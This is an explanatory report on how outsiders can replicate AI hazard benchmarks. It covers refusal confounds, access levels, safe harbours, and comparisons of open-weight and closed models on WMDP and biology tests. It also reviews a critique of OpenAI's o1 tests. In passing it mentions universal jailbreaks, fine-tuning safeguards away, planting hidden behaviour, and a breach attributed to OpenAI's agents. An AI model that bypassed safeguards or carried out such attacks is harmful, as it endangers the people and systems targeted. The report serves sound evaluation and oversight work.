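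A change of this size could ruin a replication. A model that refuses 12% of a test's questions and answers 90% of the rest correctly scores 79% if refusals count as wrong. If its refusals rise by 28 percentage points, as Gemini's did, its score falls to 54% even though its knowledge hasn't changed. Refusal rates would probably change less on exam questions than on BioTIER's requests, but an outsider can't tell how much less without running the test on both dates. Outsiders should at least record the date of each run. Developers could help by keeping the tested version available after an update. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this important for independent replication.

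### Terms of service, bans and cost

Longpre and colleagues found in March 2024 that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the work that safety researchers do, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. The terms let companies take legal action against a researcher or close the researcher's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. It is less clear whether the terms forbid asking a few thousand multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. According to Longpre and colleagues, developers often claim in their documentation to support independent research but don't state when a test would break the rules.

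"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't check the cases. It describes one case, in which the image company Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist after he showed that its system reproduced copyrighted pictures. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and companies also blocked the credit cards and email addresses researchers would need to open new accounts.

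The threat of a ban probably matters more than the number of bans. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they were tempted to study milder problems because these were less likely to get them into trouble. Much of the research concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which people could run without an account, and on OpenAI's models, where enforcement was often lax. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do such work, so it leaves out anyone the terms had deterred. Company policies may also have changed since 2024.

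Testing costs money even when no one objects. Running the whole WMDP set five times takes 18,340 requests per model. Marshall and colleagues' first round put 542 prompts to each of 52 models ten times, producing about 282,000 answers before any grading. Companies also limit how fast a customer can send requests, and Charnock and colleagues warn that these limits may prevent evaluators from collecting enough answers for a statistically sound result.

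### Testing before release

Most outsiders first get access to a model when it goes on sale, after the developer has decided it is safe to release. Even a perfect replication then comes too late to affect that decision, though it can affect the next one.

Developers give some outside evaluators earlier access, but often only briefly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed, so they rely on existing tools, including public benchmarks. But longer access can delay a release and take up the company's staff, and the developer may change the model so much in the meantime that it is no longer the one the evaluators tested.

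### Legal safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments by AI companies. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts and would review any suspension through an open appeals process. Researchers need both because a company that has promised not to sue them can still close their accounts. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and avoid harming users.

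The obvious objection is that an attacker could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that people's conduct would be judged afterwards, and anyone who broke the law or the rules would lose the protection. This reply is weaker for biology than for most subjects, because a company can't take back a dangerous answer. Their other suggestion deals with this better: universities or non-profits would approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, much as the University of Michigan has managed independent access to Meta's social media data. Longpre and colleagues concede that this would achieve little if companies accepted only a few partners or shut out their critics.

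A safe harbour also leaves the filters on. It would let researchers try to get past refusals without fear of losing their accounts, which might reduce the share of benchmark questions the model refuses, but it would not give them the version that the developer tested.

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its existing protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research", although Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still ambiguous. Two years later, a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, listed safe-harbour provisions among the clauses that developers and evaluators could put in their contracts (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). These would protect evaluators who already have a contract, whereas the original proposal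 was mainly for people who don't.

### Access levels and the EU Code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models. The Code says that "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but it doesn't specify what access evaluators should get. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and match them to those standards.

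| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Minimum time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, including a safeguards-off version, read its reasoning and switch filters on or off | 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also train it on their own data, control how it chooses words and see the probabilities it assigns to them | 20 business days | State of the art |
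| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings, and test the filters separately | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

AL1 would be enough to re-run most hazard benchmarks properly. AL2 would also let evaluators use the original WMDP scoring method, which needs the probabilities, and train the model to see whether it has abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is within reach of the leading companies today.

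Companies could dispute Charnock and colleagues' reading of the Code, particularly on access to versions without safeguards. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues infer that the same should apply to full risk assessments, because the security risks and costs are likely to be similar. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation.

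The levels have also begun to change meaning. Hurel and colleagues adopt them and call for common terms, but their AL1 covers the model's outputs and basic documentation, with the model's raw reasoning moved to AL2. They don't mention the version without safeguards at AL1. If a developer reported "AL1 access", readers wouldn't know whether the evaluators had tested the model with or without its safeguards, which is what they most need to know about a hazard score.

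Even a clear standard would apply only to evaluators that companies have agreed to work with. Academics and journalists would benefit indirectly if those evaluators published their findings.

### Vetted users

Companies can also relax the filters for users whose identity they have checked. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 to give vetted security researchers more permissive models for defensive work. Hurel and colleagues note that it covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't help someone trying to check a biology score.

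Marshall and colleagues sketch how vetting might work in biology. Verified scientists could get answers about dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses. Dual-use research accounts for 149 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous requests. The other 249 concern the topics most likely to lead to catastrophe, and models would refuse to answer them for almost everyone. Biosecurity specialists who need to test what a model can still do could get access through further vetting. A scientist with ordinary approval would therefore get only a partial score on any test that included the most dangerous topics.

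A company that chooses its own testers can leave out the people most likely to dispute its claims, even if it doesn't mean to. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing people at OpenAI made it easier to join its programmes, and that applicants without connections might never hear back.

### The security case against wider access

Companies' main argument for restricting access is security. Hurel and colleagues set it out in detail, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with financial or other support from Google, which has a stake in the conclusions. They describe seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of the model from knowledge of how the company built it, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the work ends.

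They conclude that every kind of access carries some risk, even plain querying, which is all that most benchmarks need. They rate querying as a high risk for bypassing safeguards and a medium risk for theft, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. The most dangerous kind of access lets someone alter a model's internal workings, since an attacker could plant hidden behaviour or remove the safeguards.

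The evidence that evaluators cause such harm is thin. Hurel and colleagues say that some of the threats are hypothetical, that their ratings are only indicative and that not all their examples involve evaluators. The most relevant example is LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023 and which soon appeared in full on a public file-sharing network. But those researchers had received the model itself, and a company doesn't need to hand over its model for a benchmark run.

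Hurel and colleagues recommend controlling access in proportion to the risk rather than refusing it, with measures such as passwords that expire automatically, logs of every session and security checks on evaluators. Charnock and colleagues likewise think that companies can manage most of the danger, because evaluators can work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. But they accept that a malicious evaluator could use a version with its safeguards turned off to help with a cyberattack, and that some tools for protecting secrets are still too slow or cumbersome for wide use.

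Another reply is that much of what the filters block is available elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model in Marshall and colleagues' test, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous requests. They recorded whether a model supplied what the user asked for, not whether the answer was correct, so a stronger model without safeguards could still be much more useful to an attacker.

A narrower solution for public benchmarks is an interface restricted to a defined evaluation task, one of the controls that Hurel and colleagues list. A developer could connect its safeguards-off model to an interface that accepts only the 3,668 WMDP questions and returns only the letter of each answer. Someone who stole the password would learn almost nothing that isn't already public. Outsiders would still have to trust that the interface ran the model described in the system card, and that the developer, knowing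 every question in advance, had not prepared the model for them.

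## Comparing open-weight and closed models on the same questions

Developers of open-weight models can't rely on filters to prevent misuse, so they often argue that a release adds little risk because people can already get other models that are about as capable. Researchers call this added risk the release's marginal risk. Meta concluded, for example, that its coding model, Code World Model (CWM), adds no catastrophic risk beyond what existing models pose, and Reflection AI reached a similar conclusion about Beam.

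Outsiders can test such a claim only if the new model and the existing ones have answered the same questions under the same conditions. Separate reports seldom test models under the same conditions, but with a public question set, an outsider can run all the models through one set-up.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing every open-weight release against existing tools and closed models, and notes that most current evaluations don't make this comparison systematically.

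For a single test, the claim comes down to a subtraction:

> added ability = new model's score − best score among the baseline models (or zero, if the result is negative)

Subtracting the scores of existing (baseline) models from a new model's score assumes that people who might cause harm can get the baseline models, and that the score covers everything that makes a model useful to them. Either assumption can be wrong.

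### Meta's comparison with three open models

Meta compared CWM with its own Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It chose these popular, capable models to represent what anyone can already download. All four completed the WMDP questions and several other tests, some public and some private.

| Test | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | Who can get the questions |
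|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 63.6% | 61.4% | 69.0% | 70.5% | Anyone |
| WMDP, biology | 78.1% | 86.3% | 83.2% | 86.4% | Anyone |
| WMDP, chemistry | 64.6% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 76.5% | Anyone |
| Cybench (challenges solved, of 40) | 10 | 11 | 10 | 7 | Anyone |
| BioLP-Bench | 17.7% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 15.9% | Anyone |
| VCT, text-only | 23.8% | 40.7% | 25.7% | 27.3% | Testers who obtain them by arrangement |
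| Exploit-writing challenges solved, of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Meta |

Cybench is a collection of challenges from past hacking competitions. Meta gave each model ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. BioLP-Bench asks a model to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol that would make the experiment fail.

Meta describes CWM's results as at or below those of the other open models, which is true of the best baseline model on each test but not of every baseline. CWM scored 2.2 points higher than gpt-oss-120b on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, though the gap could be chance, since each score has a margin of about two points. It also solved more Cybench challenges than Llama 4 Maverick. But CWM did not rank first on any test in the table, so the subtraction gives an added ability of zero on every test. If Meta had used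 gpt-oss-120b as its only baseline, the added ability on WMDP cybersecurity would have been 2.2 points.

Public tests rank the models differently on hacking ability. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on the WMDP cybersecurity questions and lowest on Cybench, while gpt-oss-120b scored lowest on WMDP and highest on Cybench. This may be partly because WMDP tests knowledge while Cybench tests practical skill, and partly because Cybench has only 40 challenges, so a lead of 11 to 7 isn't very reliable. An outsider who re-ran only the multiple-choice questions could confirm Meta's scores and still misjudge which model is best at hacking.

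The scores also don't measure the cost of running a model. CWM has 32 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion, so CWM needs far less hardware to run. The two models solved the same number of Cybench challenges, and Meta promotes CWM's ability to compete with larger models on programming tasks. A model that matches existing ones but costs much less to run could give more people an ability without raising the top score on any test. The same could be true of Beam, which Reflection AI says needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models of its class. Neither company considers the lower cost in its conclusion about marginal risk.

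### Beam's comparison with twelve open models

Reflection AI compared Beam with a much larger set of models: Meta's Muse Glimmer, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inkling 1T, two Kimi models from Moonshot AI, three DeepSeek models, two GLM models from Z.ai and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. For the biology tests, each model ran at its highest reasoning effort with the sampling settings its developer recommends, and could write up to about 65,000 tokens (word fragments) per reply. Most of the questions came from SecureBio.

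| Test | Questions | Beam | Highest score | Who can get the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | 62.4% | 78.2% (GLM-5.3) | Anyone |
| VCT, text-only | 107 | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | Testers who obtain them by arrangement |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) | Testers who obtain them by arrangement |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | Testers who obtain them by arrangement |
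| World-Class Biology | 96 | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | Testers who obtain them by arrangement |

Beam narrowly came first on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons. Each model answered the 100 questions three times. Beam got 183 of 300 answers right (61.0%), GLM-5.2 got 182 (60.7%), and three other models got 180 each. Beam added nothing measurable to what people could already download, but it was as capable as any open model on the knowledge test most relevant to weapons.

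Beam did worse on tasks that required it to use tools. On two tests of DNA sequence design, it ranked eleventh of the 13 models. On Irregular's 50 hacking challenges, the two strongest models solved 31. Beam was ahead of every Western open model but behind the leading Chinese ones.

Outsiders can repeat only one of these comparisons on their own. Anyone with enough computing power could download all 13 models, ask them the 408 WMDP chemistry questions and check the whole ranking. They could also extend the comparison with WMDP's other 3,260 questions, on biology and cybersecurity, which Reflection AI didn't use. Repeating the SecureBio tests would require SecureBio's cooperation, and Irregular doesn't publish its challenges. Reflection AI has said it will release its own suite of refusal tests, Iris Safety Evaluations, which would let outsiders repeat a second part of the comparison.

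The WMDP scores may understate what the models know. Reflection AI used the original WMDP scoring method, which gives the model no chance to reason first, but let the same models reason at full effort on its other knowledge tests. Meta let its models write out their answers, and its small coding model got 64.6% on the chemistry questions, slightly more than Beam. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Meta's model got 31.2%, about half of Beam's score. The two reports may have used different releases of that test, and Beam may be weak at chemistry, but the scoring method could plausibly explain much of the discrepancy. The ranking is reasonably fair because all 13 models were scored the same way, but that doesn't make 62.4% a good estimate of how much a user could get out of Beam.

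Reflection AI also compared Beam with Kimi K3 in a small trial. Twenty participants without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, as a paper exercise. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and an expert scored the plans. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user accounted for about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI accepts that the difference is not statistically significant and concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial was poorly suited to showing this because it had no group working without a model.

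### SaferAI's test of GLM-5.2

In the summer of 2026, SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, against two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on hacking and biology tasks. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the closed models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar results on its own tests, where GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

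The models differed far more in what they refused. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, and the two models therefore can't be compared on a full run of it. Counting refusals as failures wouldn't fix this, because GLM-5.2 could then outscore a more capable model just by attempting tasks the other refused.

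SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". On this view, a slightly weaker model that helps with everything may be more dangerous than a stronger one that refuses. This is a serious problem for comparisons that use only capability scores, because it makes the best closed model a poor guide to what an attacker can already use.

GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests. Reflection AI's refusal tests include conversations in which the user asks for harmful help. The table below gives the share of these requests that each model refused or steered towards something safe, for seven of the 13 models Reflection AI compared.

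| Model | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 87.4% | 85.3% | 87.8% |
| Beam | 83.3% | 86.2% | 88.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.1% | 85.1% | 81.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 65.7% | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.0% | 66.9% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.4% | 48.0% | 36.9% |

GLM-5.2 refused 0% of SaferAI's tasks but more than half of Reflection AI's harmful requests, most likely because the requests were different. Capability benchmarks usually set technical tasks that could be part of legitimate work, whereas many of Reflection AI's conversations state or imply a harmful aim, and about half contain deliberate attempts to get around the model's limits. Refusal rates are therefore worth comparing only between models that received the same requests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards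 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, which is consistent with both refusal rates.

### What makes a comparison unfair

Refusals by a new model make it seem to add less risk than it does, while refusals by a baseline model make the new model seem to add more. Meta's results include a small case of baseline refusals. On Cybench, the baseline model gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a strategy for solving a challenge without attempting it, which Meta suspects contributed to its score of zero on the hard challenges. It also refused 3% to 4% of the questions in two private biology tests that Meta had helped to write.

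Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it didn't train any of the models to stop refusing before testing them. That assumption is doubtful for a model anyone can download, since a single expert can alter the model and share the result.

OpenAI included adversarial training when it assessed its gpt-oss models before release, and concluded that the added risk was small. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which describes the assessment, acknowledges that OpenAI lacked the capacity to train every comparison model in the same way. Comparing a specially trained model with rivals without that training tends to exaggerate the risk the new model adds. This error is cautious because it works against a company trying to show little added risk, so it is much less worrying than the reverse.

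Tools and effort settings can also skew the result. Reflection AI ran Irregular's challenges in Mirror, its own agent harness, the software that lets a model issue commands and see what happens. The company says such scores reflect the harness as much as the model, and that a stronger harness could raise them materially. It had not tuned Mirror for hacking. Mirror is publicly available, so outsiders could try it with other models and public challenges, but they couldn't repeat the published comparison without Irregular's challenges.

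Scores also depend on how testers count unfinished attempts. In one of the DNA design tests, Beam made 30 attempts, two of which timed out after it repeatedly misused a tool. Reflection AI excluded those two, so Beam's 23 successes gave a score of 82.1%. Counting them as failures would have given 76.7%. Excluding them is defensible in a hazard test, where overstating the hazard is the more cautious error, but an outsider who counted timeouts as failures for a rival model would find a gap of about five points even if the two models had performed identically.

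A model's host may add filters or run it with different settings. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 in two configurations. In the first, Moonshot AI's own service ran the model with reasoning on and a filter active. In the second, a third party ran the official weights with reasoning off and no filter. Agarwal also ran three other models under the same protocol as controls, which guards against changes in the method. But the host, the reasoning setting and the filter all differed between the two configurations, so a difference in Kimi K3's results can't be traced to any one of them. Testing two more configurations, each changing a single setting, would begin to separate the causes.

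Testing GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, where the company can add filters, would give evidence about the risk from that service, while testing it on the evaluator's own machines would give evidence about the risk from releasing the weights. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* used the second approach for its separate evaluation of the model's hacking skills.

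### Choosing the baseline

Testers can remove most of the problems above with enough care. Choosing baseline models is harder because testers must judge what an attacker could really use.

Meta and Reflection AI compared their models only with other open-weight models, while OpenAI also used closed models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, both open-weight, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. gpt-oss-120b added nothing if the closed model was the right baseline, but if that model's safeguards kept attackers from using its knowledge, only the comparison with DeepSeek and Kimi can support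 that conclusion.

Closed models arguably belong in the comparison, because a determined attacker can evidently get at some of the information in them. According to The Next Web, the non-profit Far.ai tested two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, and discovered hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. But a company can repair its service after someone finds a jailbreak, and it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A closed model with good safeguards is therefore a poor baseline for a permanent release, and an open model that refuses little is a much better one.

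Reflection AI's most serious hacking rating, Critical, applies if a model makes a decisive contribution to a severe attack that would have been impossible with an already released open model or with "a frontier model without robust mitigations". This comparison covers both open and closed models, so an outsider would have to decide which closed models have robust mitigations before applying the definition.

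The hacking ability a release adds can also depend on which countries' models it is compared with. Reflection AI presents Beam as an advance for Western open-weight models, and Beam beat all of them on Irregular's challenges, but it added no hacking ability when Chinese models were included in the comparison. The wider comparison is the right one for judging misuse, because a criminal has no reason to prefer an American model. A Western company that won't use Chinese models might still see Beam as an improvement, so the same release can benefit some users while adding little danger.

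Another weakness of comparisons with existing models is that the baseline keeps rising, so a model that would have added a great deal to Meta's baseline adds almost nothing to Reflection AI's. The best open model scored 40.7% on the text-only part of VCT in Meta's comparison and 56.4% in Reflection AI's. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, Meta's best baseline model scored 48.1%, which would have put it below all 13 models that Reflection AI tested. The two companies used different releases of VCT, and perhaps of the other test, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the baseline clearly rose.

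*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* gives a reason to consider absolute risk too: a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even though no single one was a clear step up from the last. Suppose a company treats any gain under three points as immaterial, and ten companies in turn each release a model two points better than the previous best. Each can truthfully say that its release added little, but together they have added 20 points. Comparing test scores with a fixed limit or with those of a fixed older model would reveal the problem. Public question sets make it simple to compare against an older model, as long as the questions don't become too easy for current models.

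SaferAI's finding adds to the difficulty because GLM-5.2 is one of the twelve models against which Reflection AI judged Beam. If the baseline includes a permissive and capable model, every later release of similar ability looks harmless. That reasoning may be correct for each later release, since the harm became possible when GLM-5.2 appeared, but it in effect lets the least careful developer set the standard for the others.

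Companies also consider factors that no benchmark measures. Reflection AI took into account the benefit of open models to defenders when it rated Beam for hacking. There is some evidence of this benefit, since the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos thinks the benefit is overstated because attackers adapt within a week and organisations such as hospitals can't. Testing models on the same questions can show how capable they are relative to each other, but not whether attackers or defenders will make better use of them.

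### Effects on the developers

Meta and Reflection AI made their comparisons before release, when the results could still have stopped it, but both companies went ahead. Neither states how large a lead over the baseline would have changed its decision, so it is hard to know whether the comparison was a real test or a formality. Reflection AI did use other testing to change Beam. Outside contractors spent 1,500 hours trying to provoke harmful answers, and the company used failures from earlier rounds in later training.

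The evidence about Z.ai is mixed. It had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and didn't answer TechCrunch's questions about SaferAI's findings. On 14 August 2026, however, it announced that it would delay releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai said the delay was because of GLM-5.3's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. SaferAI's criticism may have influenced the decision, but the announcement makes sense without it.

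Reflection AI's refusal tests offer a rough measure of what changed between the two models. GLM-5.3 refused more harmful requests than GLM-5.2 in 13 of 15 categories of harm, including increases of 8.7 percentage points for biological weapons and 6.7 for chemical weapons. One of the two exceptions was hacking, the danger that had prompted the delay, where refusals fell from 71.7% to 65.2%. Each category has only 100 conversations, so a fall of that size could be chance. The results also come from a competitor of Z.ai. Once Reflection AI releases the conversations, anyone can run them on both models to check the results.

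## Disputing a developer's own assessment

Outsiders who dispute a rule-out claim usually complain that the developer gave no result, gave no human baseline, didn't explain its threshold (or moved it), or published a number that nobody else can reproduce. Only the last complaint requires running the model. For the others, it is enough to read the developer's report closely and know the benchmark.

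Developers sometimes run a test without publishing the score. OpenAI (2024) wrote in its *o1 System Card* that it had run the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP on its o1 models, but it gave neither score. Anyone with access to the models could have run the public questions and reported the results. The same card gives scores on a private test of practical knowledge about making pathogens for a near-final version of o1-preview but not for the final one, and outsiders can't run that test to get the missing score. Even on WMDP, an outsider's score may be too low because the model refuses to answer some questions, and it can't show what the company knew when it decided to release the model.

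A score is hard to interpret without a human baseline, because 70% might be the level of a beginner or a specialist. Creators of public benchmarks often test experts and publish the results, so readers can compare a model with experts even if the developer doesn't. VCT's published expert average, for example, can be compared with the score of any model tested in the same way. The baseline depends on who the experts were, how long they had and what tools they used, and it doesn't measure how much a novice would gain from the model.

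Disputes about thresholds are harder to settle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the safety policies of twelve developers, concluded that their commitments were often too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept them. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 54%, three times the median. The policies had improved only partly by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reported that even the fuller policies of five large developers sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. A public question set gives outsiders a scale that the developer can't adjust. If a company says that a model scoring 60% is below its threshold, and a year later says the same of a model scoring 85% on the same questions, an outsider can ask what score would cross the threshold. But nobody knows how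 much harm corresponds to a given score, so the questions can't show where the threshold should be.

The last complaint, that outsiders can't reproduce the developer's score, matters most when the two scores fall on different sides of the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, and the developer reports 45% but an outsider gets 55%, the rule-out claim is in doubt until someone explains the gap. If the developer reports 90% and the outsider gets 85%, the mismatch may be worth investigating, but neither score could support a rule-out claim. A public benchmark lets outsiders find such mismatches but can't show which tester is right.

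### Luca Righetti's critique of the o1 tests

A 2024 dispute over o1-preview shows how well an outsider can challenge a developer's assessment just by reading. OpenAI rated the model Medium for biological threats because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release only models rated Medium or below after safeguards were applied. A model would be rated High if it gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training, such as an introductory biology course. OpenAI ruled this out for o1-preview, saying that making a biological threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

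About a month after the launch, Luca Righetti's *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* examined the evidence for OpenAI's statement (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Righetti worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity. OpenAI was preparing a study in a real laboratory with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released the model without any results from it, so Righetti looked at the three multiple-choice tests that stood in for laboratory work. For each test, he asked whether it was clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory and whether the model clearly failed it.

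A benchmark can support a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the test is no harder than the real task and the model fails it. A model that fails a harder test can still be useful to an attacker.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview without safety training | o1-preview, near-final version | o1-preview, final version | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (108 questions) | 57.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% | 81% | About 79%, with internet access |
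| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios (33 questions) | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% | Not reported | About 60%, with specialist software |

The model scores in the table come from OpenAI's card. OpenAI didn't include the human scores, which come from FutureHouse, the creator of ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios.

Righetti's case is strongest on ProtocolQA. He thought the test was easier than real laboratory work, so a clear failure by the model would have been solid evidence for OpenAI's assessment. But the final model scored 81% and the experts about 79%, a difference of only about two questions out of 108. The experts may have had an advantage because they could search the internet, and it isn't clear whether o1-preview could. The model may also have had an advantage, because OpenAI reported a "consensus" over 32 attempts,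 presumably the model's most common answer, which can score higher than a single attempt.

OpenAI wrote the tacit knowledge test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and kept the questions private. OpenAI said that o1-preview without safety training did "non-trivially" better than GPT-4o, though the lead was 2.4 points. The larger problem is the lack of a human score for comparison. Righetti pointed out that hard multiple-choice tests often contain faulty questions. Only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, have an uncontroversially correct answer, and only 43% of the virology questions in the MMLU test are free of errors. If Gryphon's test has similar faults, a score of 69% might match an expert's. This is speculation, as Righetti made fairly clear, and outsiders can't check it without the questions.

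Cloning Scenarios, which asks about multi-step experiments that copy and join pieces of DNA, was the only test on which o1-preview clearly did worse than experts, scoring about halfway between them and the 20% expected from guessing. Righetti gave two reasons why the model might still be useful. First, the experts had DNA software, typically spent 10 to 60 minutes on each question and could break a problem into parts, while the model had to answer in one go without tools. Second, a person working with a model may do much better than the model alone. On an earlier OpenAI test, novices with internet access scored 20–30%, and those who also had GPT-4o scored 50–70%, even though GPT-4o alone apparently scored near zero on what may have been the same questions. As evidence against his own view, Righetti reported that the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview and other models DNA software and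 found no clear effect on their cloning scores.

Righetti's figures mostly match OpenAI's card, but he made two slips. He attributed scores of 74.5%, 69.1% and 39.4% to the near-final model, but OpenAI's charts show them for the version without safety training. He also thought it odd that four of the five models scored exactly 39.4% on Cloning Scenarios, which he took to have 41 questions. OpenAI used 33, so each question is worth about three percentage points and any model with 13 right answers scores 39.4%. Identical scores are therefore much less surprising. Neither slip affects his main argument, which depends on the final model's 81%.

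OpenAI's card also contains evidence against its own conclusion, separate from those three tests. The company asked 44 biology experts to compare its models' answers with answers by other experts. In 74.3% of comparisons, the experts judged that the answer from o1-preview (without safety training) would be easier to carry out successfully in a laboratory. They only read the answers, so this is weak evidence about how a novice would do in a laboratory. Still, it makes it harder to claim confidently that the model couldn't help with laboratory work.

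Righetti argued that OpenAI had the burden of proving the claim that allowed it to release o1-preview without further safeguards, and that its published tests didn't support that claim. He did not show, or claim to show, that the model could help a novice make a weapon. He wrote that he couldn't tell whether it met OpenAI's definition of High risk, and that he didn't know whether OpenAI could either.

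There are reasons to doubt how much ProtocolQA measures. Epoch AI later noted that its creators introduced errors into public protocols, while a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. In the comments on Righetti's post, the creator of BioLP-Bench, another test of finding mistakes in protocols, worried that the two tests gave inconsistent results. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 53% and 48% on ProtocolQA, but 17% and 7.1% on BioLP-Bench. He also said he had used graduate students for his human baseline because he couldn't afford more senior scientists. However, o1-preview scored 36% on BioLP-Bench against an estimated 38% for experts, the same pattern Righetti found on ProtocolQA.

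OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied in public, and the LessWrong copy of the post has no response from the company. Righetti credited OpenAI with publishing enough for him to dispute its assessment, and said that other companies disclosed much less. He disclosed that his employer had funded both FutureHouse tests.

### What OpenAI has changed since

The claim Righetti disputed no longer matters much, because OpenAI stopped relying on it when it switched to arguing that its safeguards would work. OpenAI's later written-answer version of ProtocolQA is more realistic than the one Righetti examined, but it creates a problem under his rule. Once a model passes the easy test, the developer needs a harder one that the model fails but that is still easier than the real task. Each new generation of models narrows the gap between that harder test and the real task.

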